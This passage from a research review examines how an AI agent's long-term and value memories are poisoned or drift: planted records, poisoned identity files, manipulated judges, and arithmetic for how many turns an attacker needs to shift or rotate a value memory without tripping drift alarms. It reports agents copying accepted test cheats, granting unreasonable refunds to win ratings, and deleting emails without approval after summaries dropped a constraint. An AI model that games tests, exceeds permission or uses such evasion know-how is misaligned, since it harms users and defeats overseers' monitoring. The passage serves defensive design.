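An attacker can also fabricate records of past conduct for the agent to copy. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) tested this on DataInterpreter, a GPT-4o-based agent that writes and runs code for data analysis. The agent retrieves records of similar tasks that went well and uses them as examples. Srivastava and He supplied a document containing code that built a memory of 100 harmless records and 10 poisoned ones when the agent ran it. The poisoned records presented unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping data checks, as proven methods.

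Poisoned records made up only 9% of the agent's memory but 23 of the 48 records (47.9%) it retrieved over 12 ordinary queries. The agent combined the results of a keyword search and a search by meaning, so a poisoned record had to rank highly in only one. Neither search accounts for whether a record is trustworthy, and according to *The Price of Safety* (2026), neither does memory retrieval in general.

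The 47.9% measures what the agent retrieved. Srivastava and He argue that the agent then imitates the records it retrieves, but they don't report how often it did. They also wrote all 12 queries themselves.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) offer some evidence in *When Agents Remember Too Much* that imitation is less reliable. They hid false facts and polite requests in emails and calendar invitations and tested five memory designs with four models. The agents stored about 98% of the entries and acted on about 60%. The rate of acting on them was lowest, at 28–63% depending on the model, for ExpeL, a design that stores past attempts at tasks. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL treating memories as examples instead of authoritative facts. However, they did not plant false successes, so they did not directly test the MemoryGraft attack.

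Srivastava and He propose that the agent defend itself by cryptographically signing each record of a completed task and ignoring unsigned records. Someone without the key could not forge a signed record. But if an attacker persuades the agent to do something unwise, the record of it is genuine and would carry a valid signature.

### Poisoning OpenClaw's character files

In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested a working OpenClaw assistant connected to Gmail, the payment service Stripe and the files on a computer. They used accounts they controlled and ran Stripe in test mode. Their 12 scenarios included sending private records to a stranger and refunding customers without authorisation. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action without asking for confirmation.

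Wang and colleagues divided what the agent keeps between sessions into three kinds. Knowledge is mainly MEMORY.md; identity covers SOUL.md and three other files about the agent, its owner and its operating rules; and capability consists of skills. Without poisoning, the harmful requests succeeded 24.6% of the time on average across four models. Poisoning knowledge raised this to 74.4%, capability to 68.3% and identity to 64.3%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the most resistant model, poisoning the identity files raised the rate from 10.0% to 33.1%.

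Agents were somewhat less likely to accept planted changes to their identity files than planted knowledge. They accepted 65–96% of the identity changes, depending on the model, compared with 88–100% of the knowledge. Once a false identity entry was in place, the harmful action followed in 61–93% of cases.

Wang and colleagues got these figures by planting the entries with prompts sent directly to the agent over Telegram. A stranger who can only email the assistant might succeed less often. The identity figures also combine results from four files. In the example they describe in detail, the false entry is a backup address in the owner's profile, which changes whom the agent trusts but not what it values. The study therefore shows that agents act on false entries in these files, but it provides less evidence about a gradual rewrite of SOUL.md.

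Wang and colleagues then tried three defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model with the highest success rates under attack.

| Defence | Knowledge poisoned | Identity poisoned | Capability poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Safety facts in MEMORY.md | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety rules in AGENTS.md | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist before each action | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

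The checklist probably works best because it applies when the agent is about to act, whereas the added facts and rules are just more text beside the poisoned text. The checklist had little effect unless the agent loaded it at the start of the session. No defence did well against poisoned skills, because a skill can contain code that runs without the model reading it.

A fourth defence, which Wang and colleagues call file protection, was an instruction to the agent to be cautious about changing its knowledge and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. It cut acceptance of planted entries from 87.0% to 5.0% on average, but it also cut acceptance of legitimate updates from 100% to between 0.5% and 13.2%, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted a larger share of planted entries (16.8%) than of legitimate ones (13.2%), so the instruction made it reluctant to write anything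 but no better at telling the two apart.

The owner might have approved some of those blocked updates, but the test did not measure this. How burdensome approval is also depends on how often a file needs to change. Having to approve every saved phone number would be tiresome, but an assistant's description of its own character should change rarely. A designer can therefore reasonably require approval for changes to the value memory while letting the agent save ordinary facts freely. File permissions would enforce this more reliably than an instruction, which the model may not follow.

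### Filters and source labels

*The Price of Safety* groups defences by whether they act when the agent stores a memory, when it retrieves one, or just before a memory affects a decision. Many filters at the storage stage look for prompt injection, which is text in a document or message that the agent mistakes for an instruction. These filters work best on text that sounds like a command, but text meant to poison a value memory can easily avoid sounding like one. PromptArmor, the best of the four filters that Dash and colleagues tested, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable instructions but 43% of those that read like ordinary information. When Torres and colleagues ran it with a ChatGPT model, it caught 85% of their commanding messages and only 6% of the polite ones.

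Torres and colleagues designed a storage policy in which a language model scores each new memory on seven points, including its source and the harm it could do, and a second model checks the first. The policy reduced the share of their attacks that were stored to an average of 15% on three models, but Llama 3.1 8B still stored 77%. The attackers did not know about the policy and did not try to get around it.

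Attackers who adapt to a defence can undo much of it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested optimised instructions not to save memories from documents, which cut Kimi K2.6's storage rate for behavioural entries to 6.2%. After they tuned the attack against those instructions, the rate rose to 64.6%.

A source label is harder to get around because the software attaches it based on where an entry came from, regardless of what it contains. In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested labels on six models in November 2026, using a simulated office job of 60 sessions with 150 planted items per model. Without a defence, the planted items later caused a wrong action in 2% of cases for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 93% for Llama 4 Maverick, with the other four models in between.

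Showing the model which memories came from untrusted sources cut the attack success rate to 0–1% for four models, but to only 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama. When the software also stopped untrusted memories from starting an action, no attack succeeded unless the simulated user approved a bad request. When that user approved half of the bad requests, attacks on Llama succeeded 15% of the time.

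Even when nobody attacked, enforcement reduced the share of requests that models handled correctly on their own. Every model handled 86% correctly, 3 to 14 percentage points less than with no defence, because the user had to decide once on each legitimate fact from outside.

Trust labels are difficult to keep in a value memory, because a summary merges its sources. When Motwani let the software merge trusted and untrusted entries, the result took the lower level of trust, so the agent treated what the user had told it as less reliable and asked again. If the result took the higher level instead, a stranger's text would be trusted as much as the user's. It is therefore safer to summarise trusted and untrusted material separately and to keep the source of every turn with the original records.

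### How outsiders can influence a numeric memory

When the memory is numeric, an outsider normally cannot write to it directly. A reviewer should still list who can change the database, the weights, the scoring prompt and the scoring model, since changing any of these can alter the numbers immediately. Anyone else can influence the numbers indirectly, either by drawing out behavior that the system then averages in or by misleading the model that scores it.

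The closest evidence for the first route comes from a text memory. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (Noor and Jiang, 2026) studies SED, a defence that learns from attacks. After each task, a judge model decides whether the agent did something harmful. If so, another model writes a security rule, which SED stores and applies to later tasks. Noor and Jiang gave the agent Slack content with a hidden instruction telling it to add an outsider to a private channel. The agent did so, and the judge correctly marked this as harmful, but the rule SED learned was often so broad that it also covered legitimate invitations.

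Before the attack, the agent completed all 50 legitimate tasks involving invitations and membership. After a single poisoned episode, it completed 18, and in a second batch of runs its success rate was 52%. Its performance on unrelated tasks did not drop, and SED still blocked the original attack. The attacker never edited the memory directly, and the episode that SED learned from really happened.

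The attack works only if the agent obeys the hidden instruction. Three newer models, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, did not obey it, so SED had nothing to learn from.

An averaged memory would react less to one episode, because each turn has a weight of only 1 − β. A run of poor scores would still lower the baseline, and if the system also writes coaching notes about the agent's weakest value, the same scores could make the agent too cautious, much as SED became. In the original SAFi design, only approved answers reach the memory, so an attacker would need the agent to give answers that pass the check but still lower the average, which favours many small shifts over one large one.

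Evidence on the second route is mixed. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes tests of 15 attacks on 12 judge models in which the judges proved widely open to manipulation. The wording of the judge's own prompt changed its resistance by up to 40 percentage points. In an attack on a commercial judge from Alibaba, manipulated text raised average scores from about 1.5 to more than 6. Tone alone can also affect judges' decisions. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) cites an experiment by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant in which adding an apology to the start of an answer shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%.

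On the other hand, Noor and Jiang failed to fool SED's judge with forged evidence or by splitting a harmful outcome into steps that each looked harmless. However, even without an attacker, the judge sometimes marked legitimate but sensitive actions as harmful, and SED learned unnecessary restrictions from these mistakes.

None of these experiments used a scorer that feeds a running average, but the arithmetic shows which scoring errors would matter. Random errors mostly cancel out, especially when β is high, while a constant error remains. If the scorer rates every answer 0.3 too high, the memory eventually settles 0.3 too high, whatever the value of β. An agent whose conduct had fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 would then keep a memory of 0.8, and even an alarm that compared its scores with a fixed anchor would not go off. To find the error, the operator needs people or a differently built scorer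 to rate a sample of the same answers.

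## Calculating how far a patient attacker can move the memory

The most useful calculations for a gradual-shift attack come from network security. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) analyses a program that protects a web server by comparing each request with a running mean of earlier requests. A numeric value memory updates in the same way, so a designer can use the paper's formulas to work out how many turns an attacker needs to move the memory, and whether some changes are impossible.

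### A detector that learns from what it accepts

The detector turns each request into a list of numbers, treated as a point in space. If the point lies within the acceptance radius r of the baseline, the detector accepts the request and averages it into the baseline. Otherwise it raises an alarm and leaves the baseline unchanged. The attacker has a harmful request that lies outside the radius. They cannot edit the baseline directly, but they can send other requests that move it towards the harmful one until the detector accepts the harmful one too.

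Kloft and Laskov consider two ways of updating the baseline. In the first, the detector remembers everything, so the baseline is the plain average of all accepted inputs. In the second, it uses a fixed window of n inputs:

c′ = c + (1/n)(x − c)

Here c is the old baseline, x is the new input and c′ is the new baseline. Collecting terms gives c′ = (1 − 1/n)c + (1/n)x, which is the exponential moving average with β = 1 − 1/n. A memory with β = 0.9 therefore has a window of 10 turns, β = 0.99 a window of 100, and β = 0.999 a window of 1,000.

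The match with a value memory is close but not exact, because in Amaya's code for SAFi every scored answer enters the average, however large its drift. The acceptance radius therefore limits only what an attacker can do without setting off an alarm, since a turn that sets one off still moves the memory.

Kloft and Laskov also assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and the current baseline, and can place each input exactly. Someone attacking an agent has less control, because they send messages and the agent's response determines the score. The results therefore give the minimum number of turns an attacker would need to succeed unnoticed, which is the right figure for a designer to plan with.

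The radius stays fixed. In the journal version, Kloft and Laskov (2012) explain that a radius that updated itself would give the attacker a second target. A value memory has the same weakness if its alarm limit depends on how much recent scores have varied. An attacker could first make the scores more erratic to widen the limit, then move the memory in larger steps.

### If the attacker controls every input

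Each update moves the baseline by 1/n of the gap between the new input and the baseline. An accepted input can be at most r from the baseline, so the attacker's best choice is a point exactly r away in their chosen direction, which moves the baseline by r/n. The acceptance region moves with it, so the next input can lie r/n further out and still pass.

It is convenient to measure displacement, D, in radii. After i attack inputs against a fixed window,

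D = i/n

If the detector remembers everything, each attack input counts for less than the one before. The first is one of n + 1 inputs, the second is one of n + 2, and so on:

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) inputs to move the baseline by D radii. The table compares the two rules for n = 100. Under the first rule, n is the number of honest inputs the detector had already averaged.

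| Displacement | Inputs needed if the detector remembers everything | Inputs needed with a fixed window |
|---|---|---|
| 1 radius | about 172 | 100 |
| 3 radii | about 1,909 | 300 |
| 5 radii | about 14,741 | 500 |

The middle column uses the logarithm, which slightly overstates the attacker's progress. Adding up the fractions gives 173, 1,919 and 14,816.

If the memory keeps every input, an attacker needs far more inputs to move the baseline a long way, but only slightly more to move it a short way. Moving it by 0.18 radii, for example, takes 20 inputs instead of 18. Keeping every input also makes the baseline almost impossible to change for good reasons, and Kloft and Laskov point out that this defeats the purpose of a detector that is supposed to adapt.

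The number of turns needed to move a value memory is the distance in radii divided by 1 − β. In the earlier example of a silent alarm, the memory is 0.8 and the limit is 0.1, so lowering the memory to 0 means moving it 8 radii. That takes 80 turns at β = 0.9, 800 at β = 0.99 and 8,000 at β = 0.999. If the agent handles 100 turns a day and the attacker controls all of them, the attack at β = 0.999 takes 80 days.

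Some designers may prefer to store n turns and average them, deleting one whenever a new one arrives. If the software deletes a turn at random, the displacement is still i/n on average. Deleting the oldest turn makes the attack faster, because that turn is usually far behind the current average and losing it also moves the average forward. Kloft and Laskov treat the two rules as much the same, and progress is linear under both. But working through the oldest-turn rule with n = 100 shows that the first radius takes about 70 inputs, and that progress then settles at nearly 2/n radii per input, almost twice the rate for the exponential moving average.

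Deleting the stored input most similar to the new one did not stop the attack in Kloft and Laskov's simulations, although the rule sounds safer because it keeps the collection varied. With 100 stored points and between 2 and 100 dimensions, the attack still progressed at a steady rate. That rate rose with the number of dimensions, and with enough of them the attack was faster than the one on the plain moving average. In a test with 250 real web requests, the attacker had to replace between 2% and 35% of them, depending on which of 20 harmful requests was to be accepted.

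A better check on individual inputs does not solve this problem, because the attack uses only inputs that pass the check. *MEMSAD* (2026) describes a detector for poisoned entries in an agent's long-term memory, with a mathematical guarantee that an operator can verify for each entry. Such a guarantee limits how much harm one accepted entry can do, but it does not limit the combined effect of a thousand entries. Text memories have the same weakness. *DriftGuard* (2026) cites an attack called MemCollusion, which combines individually harmless memory fragments into a harmful whole.

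### If honest inputs pull the baseline back

An attacker rarely controls every turn. Let ν be the attacker's share of the updates, and suppose the other inputs are honest and vary around the same average as before the attack.

An attack input pushes the baseline forward by 1/n radii. An honest input pulls it back by D/n on average, because the baseline is now D radii away from where honest inputs are centred. The expected change per update is therefore

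(ν − (1 − ν)D)/n

The further the baseline has moved, the stronger the pull back. The two forces balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, which gives the limit

D = ν/(1 − ν)

An attacker who controls 5% of the updates can hold the baseline about 0.053 radii from its starting point. With 10% they can hold it 0.11 radii away, with 20% 0.25, and with 50% 1 full radius. Waiting longer doesn't get them past these limits, because the attack slows down as it approaches them. This is a far better guarantee than remembering everything provides, since an attacker with enough time could then move the baseline any distance.

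The limit does not depend on the window size n, so a higher β only delays the attack. With a 5% share, the memory moves halfway to its limit in about 73 turns at β = 0.99 and 729 at β = 0.999.

The formula assumes that attack inputs are mixed evenly among honest ones. Suppose instead that the attacker has 50 of an agent's 1,000 turns and uses them all in one long conversation. The attacker controls every input during those 50 turns, so the memory moves by 50/n. At β = 0.999 that is 0.05 radii, about the same as the limit. At β = 0.9 it is 5 radii. Honest turns would bring the memory back afterwards, but until then the agent would have a badly distorted standard.

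A designer should therefore estimate ν over the memory's window of 1/(1 − β) turns instead of over a month of traffic. A fast memory has a short window, and one persistent user can contribute close to 100% of the updates in it. Capping the number of updates from any one user or document within a window would restore most of the guarantee.

The limit is also an average, and ordinary variation in the scores moves the memory around it. At β = 0.9 these fluctuations can exceed a limit of 0.053 radii, but at β = 0.999 they are so small that an attacker gains little by waiting for a favorable one.

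### Capping false alarms

The calculation so far includes every honest input in the average. But once the baseline has moved, some honest inputs on the side it moved away from fall outside the radius. The detector rejects them, so they no longer pull the baseline back, and the attacker's share of the accepted inputs grows. The attack can then speed up instead of slowing down.

Kloft and Laskov add a second safeguard against this. The operator sets a cap, α, on the proportion of honest inputs that the detector may reject. If the rate goes above the cap, the system assumes an attack and restores a safe earlier baseline. As long as the rate stays below it, at least a share 1 − α of honest inputs still counts, and the average displacement cannot exceed

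(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

The proof also assumes that honest inputs are spread evenly on both sides of the original baseline along the attacker's direction. With ν = 5%, a cap of 0.5% raises the limit only from 0.053 to 0.058 radii, and a cap of 1% raises it to 0.063. A cap of 10% would raise it to 0.17, so the cap has to be tight to help much.

A tight cap needs a lot of traffic. Kloft and Laskov suggest holding new inputs back, for example for 24 hours, and averaging them in only once there are enough to estimate the false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.5%, it takes about 2,000 honest inputs to produce ten false alarms. The web server in their experiments received that many requests in a few hours, but an agent with 100 turns a day would need 20 days. For an agent's conduct, someone also has to read the rejected turns to establish that they were honest.

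### The test on web traffic

To test the formulas, Kloft and Laskov recorded ten days of traffic at Fraunhofer FIRST, a German research institute. They sampled 2,950 of the 145,069 requests to represent normal traffic. Their harmful requests were 20 known exploits, inputs that make a vulnerable program run an attacker's code. The detector represented each request by the three-byte sequences it contained. Kloft and Laskov computed the baseline from 1,000 normal requests and set the radius so that 0.1% of normal traffic fell outside it.

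The exploits turned out to be close to normal traffic, between 0.058 and 0.179 radii beyond the edge of the acceptance region. The baseline has to move by that distance before the exploit passes. Rearranging the limit gives the smallest share of traffic with which an attacker can manage it:

ν = D/(1 + D)

The predicted critical shares range from 5.5% to 15.2%. Kloft and Laskov simulated attacks on the fixed-window detector for the furthest exploit, which targeted Microsoft's IIS web server and had a predicted critical share of 15.2%. The attack failed with 5%, 10% and 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%. In the 2012 version, they added the closest exploit, which had a predicted share of 5.5%. That attack failed with 4.5% and succeeded with 6%.

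These are good results for such a simple formula, especially since web requests do not satisfy all of its assumptions. But the simulated honest traffic came from a fixed pool of recorded requests, so it could not change in response to the attack. That is realistic for a web server, because visitors do not know or care what the detector's baseline is, but not for an agent that reads its own value memory before it acts.

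### If the agent follows its own memory

If an attacker moves the memory of such an agent, the agent's behaviour may also shift in honest turns, which the attacker does not touch. Those turns then pull the memory back less strongly, because they are no longer centred on the starting point.

There is good evidence that agents follow their stored experience to some degree. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studied three agents that retrieve records of earlier tasks as examples. One answered questions about health records, one planned routes for a self-driving car, and one classified attacks on networked devices. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the old output. Some of this is expected because similar tasks often have similar answers, but the agents also copied mistakes. Storing every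 finished task, right or wrong, led to lower success rates than using a fixed set of examples on health records (13.0% against 16.9%) and driving (32.5% against 40.5%), but made almost no difference on network attacks.

The effect on the attacker's limit is easy to calculate if the influence is linear. The calculation extends Kloft and Laskov's model to this case, and nobody has tested it on an agent. Let the original baseline be zero and the current memory be μ. Suppose honest conduct is centred on ρμ, where ρ is the feedback strength. At ρ = 0 the agent ignores its memory, and at ρ = 1 it follows the memory completely.

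An honest turn now pulls the memory back by (1 − ρ)D/n instead of D/n. The expected change per update becomes

(ν − (1 − ν)(1 − ρ)D)/n

and the memory comes to rest at

D = ν/((1 − ν)(1 − ρ))

| Feedback strength ρ | Limit with a 5% share | Share needed to move the memory 1 radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 radii | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.11 radii | 33% |
| 0.9 | 0.53 radii | 9% |
| 0.99 | 5.3 radii | 1% |
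| 1 | none | any |

At ρ = 0.9, the limit is ten times the one given by Kloft and Laskov's formula. An exploit that required 15.2% of a web server's traffic would require 1.8% of such an agent's turns. At ρ = 1, honest turns do not counteract the attack at all, so the memory moves by ν/n radii per turn for as long as the attacker continues. If the attacker controls 5% of turns and β = 0.99, that is one radius every 2,000 turns.

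Feedback also makes the cap on false alarms much less useful. Once the memory stops moving, the average gap between honest conduct and the memory is (1 − ρ)D, which equals ν/(1 − ν) for any ρ. An operator who counts rejected honest turns would therefore see about the same number at ρ = 0.9 as at ρ = 0, even though the memory would have moved ten times as far at ρ = 0.9.

Real agents are unlikely to be linear. A model might accept small changes in its self-description but resist a large one because of its training. Even then, the memory stops where honest conduct lags behind it by ν/(1 − ν) radii. With a 5% share (ν = 0.05), the attacker can keep moving the memory as long as the agent's honest conduct stays within 0.053 radii of it.

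A designer can estimate ρ by running copies of the agent with different memories on the same tasks. If lowering the remembered score for candour from 0.8 to 0.6 lowers average conduct by 0.1, ρ is about 0.5 over that range. An estimate made near the starting point may be too high or too low further away.

How the software uses the memory probably affects ρ strongly. SAFi gives the agent a coaching note with its weakest value and a request to improve, which should push conduct up towards a perfect score instead of towards the remembered average. A file that begins "Who You Are" prompts the agent to act as described, so a lowered standard in it is more likely to lower conduct. Neither design has a published measurement of ρ.

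Another way to weaken the feedback is to stop storing the agent's own conclusions. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, compared agents that wrote guidance for each task from records of earlier ones. Some saved the guidance for later tasks, while others discarded it after use and kept only the records. Discarding it raised the success rate in all four settings, by 3.3 to 28.0 percentage points. The tasks were household simulations and online shopping, so the result concerns competence, not values. Some feedback also remains, because the records contain actions that the discarded guidance influenced. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou stress that errors do not have to grow from one round to the next, which fits the formula, since there is always a limit when ρ is below 1.

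The surest way to get ρ close to 0 is to use the memory only for monitoring and never show it to the agent. Kloft and Laskov's original limit would then apply, but the memory would no longer help the agent behave consistently.

### Turning a memory through 90 degrees

SAFi measures drift by the angle between a turn's conduct vector and the memory, so the acceptance region is a cone instead of a ball. An idealised example shows how quickly an attacker can turn such a memory. Suppose the attacker controls every turn, the alarm fires when drift exceeds 0.1, and every conduct vector has length 1, so that turns differ only in their balance among the values.

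A drift of 0.1 means a cosine of 0.9, which corresponds to an angle of 25.8 degrees. The attacker's best choice is to get conduct at exactly that angle from the memory every time, always turning the same way. If the memory starts at (1, 0), the first such turn is (0.9, 0.436). With β = 0.9 the new memory is

0.9 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0.9, 0.436) = (0.99, 0.0436)

The memory has now rotated by 2.5 degrees. The next turn can be 25.8 degrees from this new direction, and so on. The steps grow slightly, to 2.7 degrees, because an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1, so each new turn has a little more influence on the direction.

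After 34 turns, the memory has rotated 90 degrees without triggering an alarm. At β = 0.99, this takes 335 turns. If the software rescales the memory to length 1 after each update, the rotation takes 36 and about 360 turns, respectively.

Suppose the first number stands for candour and the second for kindness. The agent's memory began as a record of perfect candour and is now a record of kindness with no candour. Its conduct changed sooner, because the conduct in each turn is ahead of the memory it is compared with. At β = 0.9, conduct is more than 90 degrees from the original memory by turn 26. An alarm that measured from the original memory would have fired on turn 2.

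For small angles, drift grows with the square of the angle, so cutting the drift limit to a quarter, from 0.1 to 0.025, only halves the permitted angle, to 12.8 degrees. The attack then takes about 70 turns at β = 0.9.

If the attacker has only 5% of the turns, evenly spread, the outcome depends almost entirely on feedback. An agent that ignores its memory keeps returning to (1, 0), which keeps the memory within about 1.3 degrees of its original direction on average. If the agent follows its memory completely, its own turns never move the memory back, and the attacker still needs about 36 turns. At 5%, that takes about 720 turns in total, or about a week for an agent that handles 100 turns a day.

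## Checking whether the memory drifts with no attacker

If nobody attacks, the formula for the attacker's limit leaves the memory exactly where it started, because it assumes that honest conduct has no bias of its own. Suppose instead that the agent regularly falls slightly short, so that its conduct averages ρμ − b, where b is the size of the shortfall and the original baseline is zero. The expected change per update is then

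(1 − β)(−b − (1 − ρ)μ)

and the memory comes to rest at

μ = −b/(1 − ρ)

A shortfall of 0.02 lowers the memory by 0.02 if the agent ignores its memory (ρ = 0), but by 0.2 at ρ = 0.9. At ρ = 1 the memory never settles, and with β = 0.99 it falls by 0.2 every 1,000 turns. The earlier example of a silent alarm also had ρ = 1, with b = 0.08.

At ρ = 1, even errors that average to zero move the memory, because nothing pulls it back. If scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 and β is 0.99, the memory will typically be about 0.3 from its starting point after 10,000 turns, in an unpredictable direction.

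Nobody has tested this extension of the formula on an agent, but research on agent memory suggests four ways a lasting bias can arise.

### Copying flawed answers

An agent gives a flawed answer, and the software stores it as an ordinary record. When a similar task comes up, the agent retrieves the record and makes the same mistake. The memory now holds two examples of the mistake, so the next search is more likely to find one. In a numeric memory, the flawed answer lowers the average, so an agent that aims for its average aims lower.

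Xiong and colleagues' agents copied their own mistakes in this way. In experiments on cheating, described in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that approval makes copying more likely. Each agent received a programming problem in which one automated test expected a wrong answer, so no correct program could pass it, and the instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests. GPT-5.6-Luna agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. When a shared record showed a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

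In the condition closest to a value memory, agents saw the accepted cheat as their own earlier attempt, and 72 of 84 copied it. All 84 copied the same cheat when it came from a teammate.

Marking the conduct as bad helped only partly. Adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, a reviewing model rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. An agent may therefore repeat bad conduct from its memory even if the entry carries a warning. If a design stores only approved answers, as the original SAFi did, and the agent can read them, any answer approved by mistake will look like accepted practice.

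The cheating also carried over to a new problem in the same conversation, where 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. But when a fresh agent received only the first agent's written notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is mildly reassuring for text memories, since short notes passed on far less of the habit than the full history did.

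Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts. Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted.

### Learning from biased feedback

Many agents store each action with the user's rating of it, and later prefer actions with good ratings. This goes wrong when the rating reflects the user's immediate satisfaction instead of the interests the agent is supposed to serve.

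*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term misevolution for harmful changes that arise as an agent improves itself through experience. In one simulation, a customer-service agent built on Qwen2.5-72B dealt with users for 100 rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, then collapsed. The logs showed that the agent had recently received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund and had concluded that refunds bring high ratings. The timing is uncertain because each checkpoint used only ten test requests, but the logs support this explanation of the collapse.

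A larger test used 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Shao and colleagues gave seven models a set of past actions with the feedback each had received, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before over what the user or the business needed. One medical agent reassured a user who had been shot and suggested deep breathing. No model made an unsafe choice without the memories. This is strong evidence that a biased record can cause bad decisions. However, the researchers wrote the records by hand, so the test doesn't show how often such records develop.

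Memory can also weaken an agent's safety training when the stored experience contains nothing obviously harmful. Shao and colleagues had an agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of ordinary software repairs and summarise the strategies it had used. With those strategies in its context window, the agent's refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% without memory to 54.4%, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Part of the change may come from having any long coding text in the context window.

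Telling the agent that its memories were "for reference only" and that it had to decide for itself raised refusals to 66.9%. In the tests with past ratings, the same instruction cut unsafe choices from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Designers should include the instruction because it takes almost no effort to add, but most of the problem remains.

### Losing exceptions in repeated summaries

Consider an invented assistant that pays invoices and rewrites its self-description each month to keep it short.

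| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | I pay invoices promptly. If the account number has changed, I first phone the supplier on a number I already have. |
| Summary 1 | I pay invoices promptly and phone the supplier if the account details look wrong. |
| Summary 2 | I pay invoices promptly and check anything that looks wrong. |
| Summary 3 | I pay invoices promptly. |

The first summary substitutes an impression for a fact that the assistant can verify, and it no longer rules out phoning a number printed on a forged invoice. The second drops the phone call, and the third drops the exception. Each version is a fair summary of the one before, so a reviewer who compared only neighbouring versions might approve all three.

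Experiments on compaction show similar losses. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compress 20 real sets of agent instructions, aiming for half the length each time. The prompt asked it to keep every safety rule word for word, but only 53% of the rules survived one round and 10% survived five. Repeated halving is harsher than the compression most value memories would undergo.

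Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, studied agents that summarised their own work during long programming tasks. The agents had to follow three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth left out about two. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules, while those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7. Once a summary leaves out a rule, the next one cannot restore it, because the agent writes each summary from the previous one.

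In 44 real coding sessions, Salle and colleagues identified 269 instructions that users had given before the agent summarized the session. The summaries kept 81% of them. They lost only 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone. Salle and colleagues suggest that a model keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it can continue without the restrictions. A value memory consists mainly of statements about how to act and what to avoid, which are the kinds of instructions the summaries lost most often.

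In the programming tasks, cheating began before the first summary, so losing a rule does not always explain later misconduct. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) gives a clearer case of harm from losing a rule. A user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent obeys until a summary drops that condition and describes the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. When the user then asks it to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval.

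Estimates of the loss vary widely. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a review, gives 17% as the average share of user constraints kept in that study's tests, far below the 81% in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues note that the lower figure comes mostly from open-weight models with smaller context windows. A designer therefore needs to measure the loss with the model and summarising prompt that the agent will use.

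The review suggests that rewriting, rather than shortening, causes the loss. It cites an experiment in which replacing old tool results with placeholders worked as well as summarising them. The suggestion is plausible, but the experiment could not have detected a lost rule. It measured how many coding problems the agents solved, and as Salle and colleagues note, both methods kept the original instructions in the context window.

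A summary can also make a statement stronger than its source. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests whether memory systems turn tentative or second-hand remarks into unqualified facts, preferences or standing rules. According to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, this happened in 48 of 49 combinations of model and memory system. In a value memory, "I may have been too blunt on Tuesday" could become "I am too blunt". *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) adds that a summary restates the agent's situation in a different voice, which can change how settled a question seems and how cautious the agent should be.

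One remedy is to exempt rules from summarising. Zerhoudi and colleagues had a model classify every line, then copied the rules unchanged and compressed the rest. This kept 96% of the rules over five rounds, but it protects only the rules that the classifier recognises. GPT-5.4-mini recognised every rule phrased as a command but only 62% of those phrased as statements, such as "the patient is allergic to penicillin". When the prompt instead asked whether removing the line could make some action unsafe, the model recognised 90% of the statements. Self-descriptions consist mostly of statements, so a value memory needs either this kind of prompt or a person to mark the rules by hand.

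### Revising aims after reflection

An agent may also change its values deliberately. Suppose candour and kindness conflict in a conversation with a grieving user. The agent decides that kindness matters more and saves that conclusion. In a later session it treats the note as a settled principle and applies it to a code review, where the user wanted candour. If it then saves the review as an example of acting on the principle, the principle appears better supported.

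*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, a forum post from 2026, lists several things that could prompt such reflection, including conflicts between goals, unclear human preferences, new beliefs about the world, and developers who encourage the agent to examine its values. One possible result is value systematization, in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. A person who moves from everyday morality to utilitarianism does something similar.

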